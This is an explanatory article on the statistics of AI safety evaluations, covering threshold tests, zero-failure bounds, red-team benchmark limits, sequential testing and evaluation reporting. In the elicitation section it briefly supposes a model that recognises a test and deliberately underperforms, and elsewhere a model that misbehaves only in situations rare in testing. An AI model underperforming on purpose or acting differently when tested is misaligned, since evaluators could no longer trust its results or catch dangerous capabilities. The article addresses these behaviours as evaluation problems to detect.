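The starting assumption stands unless the data are strong evidence against it, so the choice of assumption matters a great deal on short tests. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 70% of the time, the threshold for danger is 50%, and the evaluator runs the task ten times. If the evaluator starts by assuming that the model is safe, only 9 or 10 successes are significant evidence of danger at the 5% level, and the model will score lower than that 85% of the time. If the evaluator instead assumes that the model is dangerous, only 0 or 1 successes are significant evidence of safety, and this model would score that low about once in 7,000 tests.

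Other fields have faced the same problem. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* reviewed 16 papers and found that seven argued that a remote service was no worse than the usual one mainly because a test had found no significant difference. European guidance on pesticides, *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, now starts field studies from the assumption that the pesticide does harm. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, which concerns genetically modified crops, explains that this assumption has a practical advantage because it makes whoever claims safety responsible for running an experiment large enough to show it. If a study instead starts from the assumption of no harm, a developer benefits from running a small experiment.

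### When a result supports neither claim

Suppose a regulator treats a dangerous capability as present if a model succeeds on at least 50% of tasks of some kind. A model that succeeds on 20 out of 50 tasks has an observed rate of 40%, but a model with a true rate of 50% would succeed on 20 or fewer about 10% of the time. The result therefore does not rule out the capability at the 5% level, and the exact 95% upper bound on the true rate is 52.6%. With 40 successes out of 100, the observed rate is the same, but the p-value falls to 0.03 and the upper bound to 48.7%, which rules out a true rate of 50% or more at the 5% level.

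The table gives the scores that support each claim at the 5% level.

| Tasks | Shows a rate below 50% | Supports neither claim | Shows a rate above 50% | Chance of showing a rate below 50% if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–1 | 2–8 | 9–10 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0–18 | 19–31 | 32–50 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0–41 | 42–58 | 59–100 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0–473 | 474–526 | 527–1,000 | above 0.999 |

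An inconclusive result is still informative. Under a uniform prior, 20 successes in 50 trials give a posterior probability of 0.08 that the true success rate is above 50%. Whether that probability is low enough depends on how bad it would be to miss the capability.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026 workshop) treats a claim of absence as this kind of one-sided test. It derives exact power curves for the test, along with a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. It also applies these methods to published evaluations and finds that several widely cited ones that reported the absence of a capability were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

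Some tests are too short for any score to support the claim. If an evaluator runs 20 trials to show that a success rate is below 5%, the p-value is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, even if the model never succeeds. Getting the p-value below 0.05 takes at least 59 trials with no successes, or 93 with one. Even 59 trials are enough only for a model that hardly ever succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of producing no successes in 59 trials.

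*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, shows how to report an inconclusive safety result. Answers fell below a safety floor in 6 of 72 cases when the model followed the policy under study and in 1 of 72 when it did not. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 15.7. *PresenceBench* gives the counts and the interval without claiming that the policy is either harmful or harmless.

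A claim of harmlessness would need a limit on acceptable harm. *SafeStart* (2026), which studies the safety cost of running a model with fewer active components, sets this limit at three points. It counts its method as no worse than the original model only if the upper end of a 90% interval for the increase in harmful answers (a one-sided 95% bound) is below the limit. The *PresenceBench* result is far from meeting such a standard, even though the difference is not statistically significant.

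*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) explains that calculating a test's power from the observed score is useless for defending an inconclusive result, because power calculated that way is just the p-value in another form. It is better to collect more evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of running in-depth tests whenever the preliminary ones "cannot rule out" a hazardous capability, so that an inconclusive result leads to more testing instead of release by default.

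### No failures in n attempts

For rare failures, the most common result is none at all. If a model fails at rate p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p_U)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound for a score of zero. For the shortcut, write 0.05 as $e^{-2.996}$. Then $p_U=1-e^{-2.996/n}$, and since $1-e^{-x}$ is slightly less than x when x is small,

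$$p_U\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths in their first series of keyhole operations. The rule's bound is always slightly higher than the exact one, so it is cautious.

| Attempts without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n | Chance of no failures if the model fails once in 1,000 |
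|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 98% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | below 0.01% |

Results like the one in the first row occur in practice. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model produced no failures in three samples. For any one of those combinations, the result is compatible with a failure rate above 60%.

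A single failure in 520 attempts raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 0.91%. The bound also depends on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n, or 0.71% for 520 attempts with no failures.

The bound is a pessimistic limit and should not be used as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds, such as by multiplying them to estimate the risk that two safeguards both fail. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that cautious bounds can make later decisions worse, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative" by using a prior that reflects what is known.

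The prior matters much more here than it did for a score of 85%. After 520 attempts without a failure, the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 0.1% is 0.41 under the uniform prior and 0.69 under the Jeffreys prior, and both are standard choices for an analyst who claims no prior knowledge. Because the data contain so little information, a Bayesian has to defend the choice of prior, and a regulator who doesn't accept it is better off with the bound.

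### What a clean red-team result is worth

In a *red-team* evaluation, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur's July 2026 analysis, mentioned earlier, examined eight test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts that people cite to support safety claims. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to those prompts, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would get the same result 59% of the time. With a million similar requests a day, that model would give about 1,000 harmful answers a day.

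Kaur's main argument uses a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much a result should change someone's mind. Suppose the model's harm rate is either $p_u$, which is unacceptable, or $p_s$, which is acceptable. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is the chance of that result under the first rate divided by its chance under the second:

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unacceptable by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. A Λ₀ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a Λ₀ of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable rate because safety reports often claim a reduction of that size.

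| Unacceptable rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

In the first row, a regulator who began with even odds that the model is unacceptable would lower that probability to about 0.07. In the second row, the probability would fall only to 0.44, because a clean result is likely at either rate. Kaur therefore concludes that safety benchmarks provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones.

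The same comparison shows that one observed failure can be weak evidence for the higher failure rate, or even evidence for the lower one. When the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure in 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which raises the probability of the higher rate from 0.5 to 0.61. When they are 1% and 0.5%, the expected numbers of failures are 5.2 and 2.6, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. However, a single reproducible failure is close to decisive evidence against the claim that the model *cannot* produce the harmful output, and no number of clean results can support that claim as strongly.

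How small the likelihood ratio must be depends on the stakes. If L is the harm from releasing an unacceptable model divided by the harm from needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and O₀ is the prior odds, release does less expected harm than delay only when Λ₀ is at most 1/(L·O₀). If a regulator has even prior odds and considers releasing an unacceptable model 100 times worse than delaying an acceptable one, Λ₀ must be 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts for an unacceptable rate of 1% and 92,097 for one of 0.01%.

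Kaur uses this to derive a limit on what any fixed set of prompts can certify. The required number of prompts is roughly −ln Λ₀ / (p_u − p_s), which grows without limit as the rates shrink. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds of an unacceptable rate when that rate is below about 0.0014%. For such failures, Kaur argues, evaluators should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

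This limit depends on inputs that someone has to choose, so Kaur's statement that its position is not a matter of judgement is true only after they are chosen. If the acceptable rate is zero instead of half the unacceptable one, the limit falls by half. A budget of a million prompts would lower it tenfold. Even with these changes, a 520-prompt test is too small for failures that happen once in 100,000 attempts. It is unknown whether the most catastrophic failures are that rare, and Kaur makes the claim conditional on it.

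### When the attempts are not independent

The calculations for a test with no failures assume that each prompt is an independent chance to see one, but real suites often contain many variations on a few templates. Suppose the 520 prompts are ten variations on each of 52 templates. If a model always fails on all ten variations or none, the test has only 52 independent attempts, and the upper bound is 5.6% instead of 0.57%. If the correlation between variations is only 0.1, a beta-binomial model of the groups gives a bound of 0.82%. Dividing 520 by the design effect and treating the result as the number of independent prompts gives 1.09%. This difference is one reason Kaur advises modelling the grouping directly.

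The definition of an attempt also matters. Kaur counts an expert tester's campaign of 100 prompts, each chosen in light of the previous answers, as one trial. In Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, for 4 of 328 prompts, graders judged at least one of five sampled answers worse than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of *prompts* with such an answer is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual answers, so the rate per answer matters more to them, but nobody can calculate it because the report did not give the number of bad answers out of the 1,640.

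Even an independent sample of test prompts may differ from what users send. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves badly only in situations that are rare in testing but common in use, like a self-driving car rarely tested in snow. An evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε test inputs to have a probability of 1 − η of meeting a situation that makes up a share ε of them. For example, a 95% chance of meeting a one-in-1,000 situation requires about 2,996 inputs.

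Srivastava also proves that if the situation makes up a share δ of real use, and average harm there differs by L on a scale from 0 to 1, no method based on m random test inputs can guarantee an expected error below

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If δ = 0.5, L = 1 and a situation occurs in one in 100,000 test inputs, a 520-prompt test leaves an error of at least 12 percentage points for the worst possible model. The rule of three would suggest a harm rate below 0.6%. Real models may not behave this way, but the result shows that the rule's upper bound applies only to inputs like those in the test.

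### Estimating failures too rare to count

Counting failures from a single answer per prompt can miss those with very low probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be. Given 313 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its most likely response. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. A request counts toward the second figure even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the figure doesn't mean that the model is usually unsafe. But even a very small probability of a harmful answer matters for a system that answers billions of requests.

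Taking 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They draw answers from a modified copy of the model that fails more often, then correct for the modification. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of an answer x from the original and the copy, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from k answers is

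$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

If the copy gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, ordinary sampling would usually find no failures in 500 answers. The estimates are unbiased in theory, but an individual estimate can still be far too low if the copy seldom produces the kind of failure the original is prone to.

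*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that avoids this risk. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up the probabilities of those they find. Harmful answers that the search misses can only add to the total, so the sum never exceeds the true failure rate, whereas a confidence bound has a 5% chance of being wrong.

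In one experiment with a small Llama model, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate ran from 0 to 5.2%. With the same computing budget, the tree search gave a proven lower bound of 0.00004%, or about one in 2.4 million. This shows that the failure is possible, but showing that it is rare requires an upper bound, which is still 5.2%.

The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, requires access to the model's token probabilities, and depends on the grader. In three of the experiments, the grader flagged any answer containing one of a few listed words, which a harmless answer could also contain. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts. This would matter a lot because Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several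 orders of magnitude.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of a bad answer for each test prompt, then uses extreme-value statistics to predict the highest such probability among the far larger number of prompts that users will send. The forecast is reliable only if future prompts resemble the tested ones and the test has captured the shape of the distribution's tail.

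### When the test understates the capability

A model may fail a task it can do because the testers did not bring out the ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations establish a minimum level of capability but not how much more a model can do. A 95% *upper* confidence bound on the success rate therefore applies only to how often the model would succeed with the same tools, instructions and effort, not to the most it can do.

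If elicitation is weak, a larger test makes a false claim of safety more likely. Suppose the threshold is still 50%, and a model would succeed on 60% of dangerous tasks with good tools but only 40% in the evaluator's set-up. By the last column of the earlier table, the evaluator wrongly rules out the capability 34% of the time with 50 tasks, 62% with 100 and almost always with 1,000, even though the p-value is correct for the set-up tested.

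The statistician Stephen Senn (1993) described the same problem in drug trials that aim to show that two treatments are equally good. He noted that only finding a difference proves that a trial was capable of finding one, so a result of no difference leaves this unproven. Likewise, a model's failure on a dangerous-capability test doesn't prove that the test could have detected the capability.

Evaluators can get that proof from a *positive control*, a model that is known to have the capability. They test it with the same procedure and see how often the capability appears. Kaur replaces the two harm rates in the likelihood ratio with $q_1$ and $q_0$, the chances that the procedure finds the harmful behaviour in an unacceptable model and in an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one independent campaign that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.11. With a fixed set of prompts and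 harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. If the chances are 90% and 85%, the ratio is 0.67, so finding nothing is weak evidence even though the procedure would usually find the behaviour in an unacceptable model.

Control experiments also need enough campaigns. If the procedure works in 8 of 10 campaigns on the control model, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is only 49%. The procedure may also be less effective on the model of interest than on the control, for example if the model of interest recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

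A margin of safety can cover part of the remaining doubt. Suppose the evaluator has good reason to think that the test brings out at least 80% of the success rate that a determined user could achieve. To rule out a real rate of 50%, the evaluator must then show that the test rate is below 40%. On 100 tasks, that means at most 31 successes, compared with 41 if no margin were needed. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that claims of inability need a large margin because people may later give a model better tools. The 80% assumption is the weak point, since adding test items cannot establish it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds on capability and disclose how they elicited them, so that others can judge what the test left out.

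Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how such gaps delay the discovery that a model has crossed a threshold. They place capabilities on a single scale of danger y and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of a model's danger. The *test sensitivity* r(y) describes how likely tests around level y are to detect a capability that is there. For a model at level $y_t$, the chance that the tests miss its crossing of a threshold $y^*$ is

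$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. If the sensitivity stays at 0.5, the chance that the crossing is still undetected when models reach level 10 is e^(−2.5), or 0.08. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody has built tests for the most dangerous capabilities, the chance rises to e^(−0.9), or 0.41. The model excludes false alarms, so the estimate of danger can be too low but never too high. At a constant sensitivity of 0.5, it eventually settles about two levels below the true level.

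Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and explain that it is hard to infer sensitivities from real evaluations. In the formula, detection depends on sensitivity above the threshold, so tests that stop at the threshold will often miss a model that has just passed it. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold into the poorly tested part of the scale, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80%.

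## Repeated looks, several thresholds and reused tests

The error rates in earlier sections apply when an evaluator runs one test of a planned length and makes one comparison. But evaluators may check the score while the test is running, test many capabilities, or try several prompts and report the best score. Each of these practices gives a model below the threshold extra chances to pass by luck, and the usual calculation includes only one chance.

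### Stopping as soon as the model passes

Suppose an evaluator applies the exact 5% test against a threshold of 80% after 50 items and again after 100. The model passes if it has at least 45 right at the first look or at least 87 right at the second. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% has a 4.8% chance of passing at the first look and a 2.9% chance of failing the first but passing the second, so its total chance of passing is 7.7%.

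The error keeps growing with more looks. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated this growth for trials that compare two treatments. The last two columns of the table give the length of a corrected trial as a percentage of the length of a trial with one look, both with 90% power.

| Looks | Error rate with a 5% test at each look | Level needed at each look for 5% overall | Maximum length | Average length if the expected difference is real |
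|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% | 110% | 78% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% | 121% | 69% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% | 127% | 67% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% | 133% | 67% |

These error rates count false differences in either direction. Suppose an evaluator checks a 500-item test after every 50 items and passes the model once the lower end of its two-sided 95% interval is above the threshold. Only errors that overestimate accuracy can wrongly pass a model exactly on the threshold, so the chance of passing it is about half of 19%, or nearly 10%, instead of 2.5% with a single look. With no limit on the number of looks, that model would eventually pass.

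The simplest remedy is to declare n in advance and make no decision before the end. This requires no extra items, but the evaluator can't stop early when the answer is obvious or respond to a near miss by adding 100 items and repeating the 5% test.

Pocock's method sets the number of looks in advance and uses a stricter significance level at each. In one lymphoma trial, the p-value at the last of five looks was about 0.04, above the required 0.0158. Distinguishing 85% accuracy from 80% takes about 620 items with one look, at a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and 90% power. With five looks, the test can take up to about 750 items, but it takes about 420 on average for a model with 85% accuracy.

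### A look after every item

The *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the evaluator look after every item. It compares two accuracies, here 80% and 85%, as follows:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. After a right answer, add ln(0.85/0.80) = 0.061. After a wrong one, add ln(0.15/0.20) = −0.288.
3. Pass the model if the total reaches the upper boundary A, fail it if the total reaches the lower boundary B, and otherwise run another item.

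With α for the tolerated rate of wrong passes and β for wrong fails, *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) gives Wald's boundaries as

$$A=\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad B=\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

For α = 5% and β = 20%, the boundaries are 2.77 and −1.56. A model passes if its first 46 answers are all right and fails if its first six are all wrong. With 85 right out of 100, the total is 0.84, which is between the boundaries, so the test usually continues.

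This test takes about 150 items on average if true accuracy is 80% and 230 if it is 85%, by Wald's approximation, which slightly understates the length. The fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 368. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) recounts Wald and Wolfowitz's proof that no test with equal or lower error rates is shorter on average at either accuracy. Savings are larger for models far from the threshold, and a model with 95% accuracy passes after about 65 items on average. Bhardwaj reports 78% fewer trials in tests of AI agents, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report up to 40% fewer when a dangerous capability is absent. But an individual test can run much longer than average, so the evaluator needs a budget cap and a rule for what happens when a test reaches it.

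### Intervals that stay valid

The SPRT gives a verdict but no interval for the accuracy. The ordinary interval doesn't fill this gap, because its coverage holds only for a number of items chosen in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each item, that all contain the true accuracy at once with at least the stated probability. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, write the condition as

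$$P(\text{there is any } n \text{ for which } p\notin C_n)\le\alpha$$

where $C_n$ is the interval after n items.

To see how this is possible, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that a model's accuracy is above 80%. Each right answer multiplies the money by 0.85/0.80 = 1.0625, and each wrong one by 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. If the true accuracy is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.0625 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 at any point is therefore evidence against an accuracy of 80% at the 5% level.

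A confidence sequence runs a bet like this against every possible accuracy and keeps those against which the gambler has never reached $20. In a simple version, the gambler spreads the initial $1 evenly over all rival accuracies. After k right answers out of n, the interval contains every p for which

$$P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)=k)>\frac{0.05}{n+1}$$

For 85 right out of 100, this interval, which allows stopping at any time, runs from 71% to 94%, compared with 77% to 91% for an interval with n fixed in advance. If the score stayed at 85%, the lower end would rise above 80% after about 770 items, instead of about 250. Bets aimed at one threshold need fewer extra items.

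*CELEUS* (2026) reduces the number of items to evaluate by choosing informative ones and predicting results on the rest from scores that are easier to obtain. It reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated items than the methods it was compared with. Its interval for a wider population also needs a margin for the choice of item pool. For a pool of 1,000 items, with a 2.5% error probability allotted to this margin, the margin is 4.7 points either way, which is nearly as large as a five-point lead. Hsu and Shekhar found that picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than their own adaptive rules.

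### Whether the stopping rule matters to a Bayesian

A Bayesian can object that none of this is necessary. With a uniform prior, 85 right out of 100 gives a posterior probability of 0.88 whether the evaluator planned 100 items or stopped there because the score looked good. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) gives a short proof. The answers determine when the rule stops the test, so, given those answers, the probability of stopping there is 1 under every hypothesis and cancels out of Bayes' rule. The paper quotes a 1963 paper that called it "entirely appropriate to collect data until a point has been proven or disproven".

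The long-run rate of false declarations does depend on the stopping rule. If an evaluator passes a model when its posterior probability reaches 0.95, the pass marks at 50 and 100 items are 45 and 87, the same as for the exact test. A model with 80% accuracy therefore passes 7.7% of the time here too. Ryan, Brock and colleagues (2020), in *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses*, found the same kind of inflation in two case studies of Bayesian drug trials. They suggested that it may be useful to stop controlling this error rate in trial design. *Statistical significance and its critics* replies that the error rate would still be high but the posterior would not reflect it.

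If true accuracies follow the prior, at least 95% of the models that pass at a posterior of 0.95 are above the threshold, under any stopping rule. But de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, point out that most people use a default prior for convenience, not because it describes their beliefs. Suppose a developer's models all have a true accuracy of exactly 80%, so none exceeds the threshold. Every pass is then false, however high the posterior, and more looks produce more false passes.

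A safety report needs a limit on the long-run rate of false declarations, calculated for the stopping rule the evaluator used. The developer often decides when to stop and has a stake in the result, and a regulator may not share the developer's prior. A posterior alone does not protect the regulator from a developer who keeps testing until the posterior probability looks good. The posterior is still useful to a decision-maker who accepts the prior.

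A report can provide both. The US drug regulator's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (FDA, 2026), covers success criteria and how a trial design performs over repeated use. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains that developers can calibrate Bayesian designs to traditional error rates. For ten planned looks, Pocock's figures imply a posterior cut-off of about 0.995, instead of 0.975, to keep the rate of wrong passes near 2.5%.

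### Twenty capabilities at once

Suppose an evaluator tests a model for 20 capabilities, each at a 5% error rate, and the model is exactly at the threshold for each one. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% error rate by the number of claims, here 20, which gives 0.25% per test. It works even if the tests are related. On 100 items with a threshold of 80%, it raises the pass mark from 87 correct answers to 91. A model with 85% accuracy then passes 5.5% of the time instead of 35%. For that model to pass 80% of the time, the test needs about 810 items per capability instead of 368. Holm's method has the same guarantee and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cutoff.

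Whether a correction is necessary depends on the claim. Suppose a report declares a model safe only if all 20 dangerous capabilities test below their limits at the 5% level. If any capability is really at or above its limit, its test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, so the chance of wrongly declaring the model safe is also at most 5% and no correction is needed. However, requiring the model to clear every test reduces power. If each test has an 80% chance of clearing a safe model and the tests are independent, the model clears all 20 only about 1% of the time. For a limit of 50% and a true rate of 40%, an 80% chance of clearing all 20 requires about 380 tasks per capability, compared with about 150 for one capability alone. A correction is needed if readers will instead rely on individual entries in a list of absent capabilities.

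An evaluator who uses a lower confidence bound also needs no correction when comparing one score with several thresholds, because the same bound applies to every threshold.

### Reporting the best of several versions

A model with 75% accuracy answers at least 80 of 100 test items correctly about 15% of the time. If a developer tries ten prompts or checkpoints (saved versions from training) that all have 75% accuracy, and their scores are independent, at least one reaches 80 about 80% of the time. If all ten have a true accuracy of 80%, the best score averages about 86%. Versions tested on the same items tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the best score less inflated. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, it averages about 84%.

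The cleanest remedy is to choose the version on one set of items and test only that version on fresh ones, which requires a second set. If fresh items are too expensive, the developer can apply a Bonferroni correction for ten versions, which again means a pass mark of 91 out of 100. This is valid only if the developer fixed all ten versions before seeing any scores on those items. Picking the highest score is cautious when claiming that a capability is absent, but picking the lowest would be misleading.

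### Agents that reuse their benchmarks

AI agents can now propose changes to a system, test them on a benchmark and use the scores to decide what to try next. Later versions then depend on the items used to test them, so the Bonferroni correction no longer guarantees the error rate. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* and proposed a method called REUSE.

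REUSE tells the agent only which version it accepted, if any, and never the scores. The test items can then influence later proposals only through the record of past decisions, and there is a limited number of possible records. REUSE divides the error budget among all of them. If the agent proposes K candidates per round, each comparison in round t after p acceptances gets

$$\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\times(p+1)(p+2)}\;\times\;\frac{1}{\binom{t-1}{p}\times K^{p}\times K}$$

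In the second fraction, the binomial coefficient counts the possible sets of rounds in which the acceptances happened, $K^p$ counts the possible choices of winning candidates in those rounds, and the last factor of K accounts for the current candidates. The first fraction keeps the total within α however long the search lasts.

The budget shrinks quickly. With α = 5% and eight candidates, a comparison in round three after one acceptance gets 0.0005%. By default, half of that goes to the decision and half to a lower bound on the improvement. If the new and old versions get different results on 100 items, the new one must do better on at least 73 of them, compared with 59 for a single test at the 5% level.

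In the experiments, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed changes to a program that classifies forest types. Each search lasted 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round. Sun and colleagues ran 30 searches per method and checked each accepted change on 50,000 separate examples. The table gives the results when each search reused 2,000 test items.

| Method | Changes accepted per search | False improvements, all searches | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
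|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Build on any of the four best versions | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni for 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

In the second row, 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. These changes did little harm to the finished program, since accepting the best score produced as large a final gain as REUSE. But they made the reported score on the reused items overstate the gain by an average of 0.43 points, which is enough to change the verdict for a model close to a threshold.

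Much of REUSE's advantage over Bonferroni probably comes from testing less often. It screened candidates on separate development data first, and in ten further searches it used the test items only 4.3 times per search on average. A variant that used them in every round also accepted no false improvements, but it accepted only 1.0 change per search, fewer than Bonferroni. The models tested were ordinary classifiers, so the effect may differ in size for language models. The guarantee also requires that the test items played no part in development, which is hard to establish for a public benchmark whose questions may be in a model's training data.

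## How to write the statement in an evaluation report

A reader can check a threshold statement only if the report gives enough detail to repeat the calculation, and most published results lack that detail. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models in *EVALUATION CARDS*. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the source left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. Where more than one organisation had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. In the running example, where a model gets 85 of 100 items right against a threshold of 80%, a difference that large could change the conclusion. Readers can seldom notice such differences, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

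### What the reader needs

The table lists the details that matter for a threshold claim. The entries for the running example assume that the evaluator drew the 100 items at random from a large question bank.

| What to report | Running example | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, items scored and items dropped | 85 of 100, none dropped | Whether 85% means 17 of 20 or 425 of 500 |
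| Threshold and when the evaluator chose it | 80%, before the first run | Whether it moved after the score came in |
| Population | All questions in the bank | Whether the claim covers new questions or only these 100 |
| Method and any prior | Exact bound; uniform prior | Which of several possible probabilities the number is |
| Runs per item and how they combine | One run | Whether the score counts single attempts or the best of several |
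| Groups of related items | None | How many independent items the test is worth |
| Stopping rule and versions tried | 100 items fixed in advance; one version | How many chances the model had to pass by luck |
| Model version, prompt, tools, settings and scoring of refusals | Full list in an appendix | Which system the claim is about |

Dropped items are easy to overlook. Suppose the software discarded six of 106 test items because it couldn't read the model's answers, and the model got 85 of the remaining 100 right. Reporting "85 of 100" would be accurate. But if those six count as wrong, the score is 85 of 106, or 80.2%, and under a uniform prior the probability that true accuracy exceeds 80% falls from 0.88 to 0.48.

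The rule for combining runs can matter even more. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each item on one attempt, and the evaluator gives it two attempts and counts the item as solved if either succeeds, the model will score 84% on average. This is a reasonable measure for a user who can try twice and recognise the right answer. A reader who sees only "84%" will probably assume that the model had one attempt.

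The date of the threshold also matters because an evaluator who can't show that accuracy exceeds 80% might report that it exceeds 75% instead. This is statistically valid, since a lower bound on accuracy supports the claim for every threshold below it. But the reader never learns that the test failed to show 80%, which the evaluator originally chose for a reason. The report should keep the original threshold and say what decision depends on it, which developers often failed to do for their rule-out thresholds.

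### What official guidance covers

NIST's voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and not extending claims beyond a benchmark's intended scope, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. One of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. NIST released the first draft in January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described the practices as preliminary and invited comments until the end of March.

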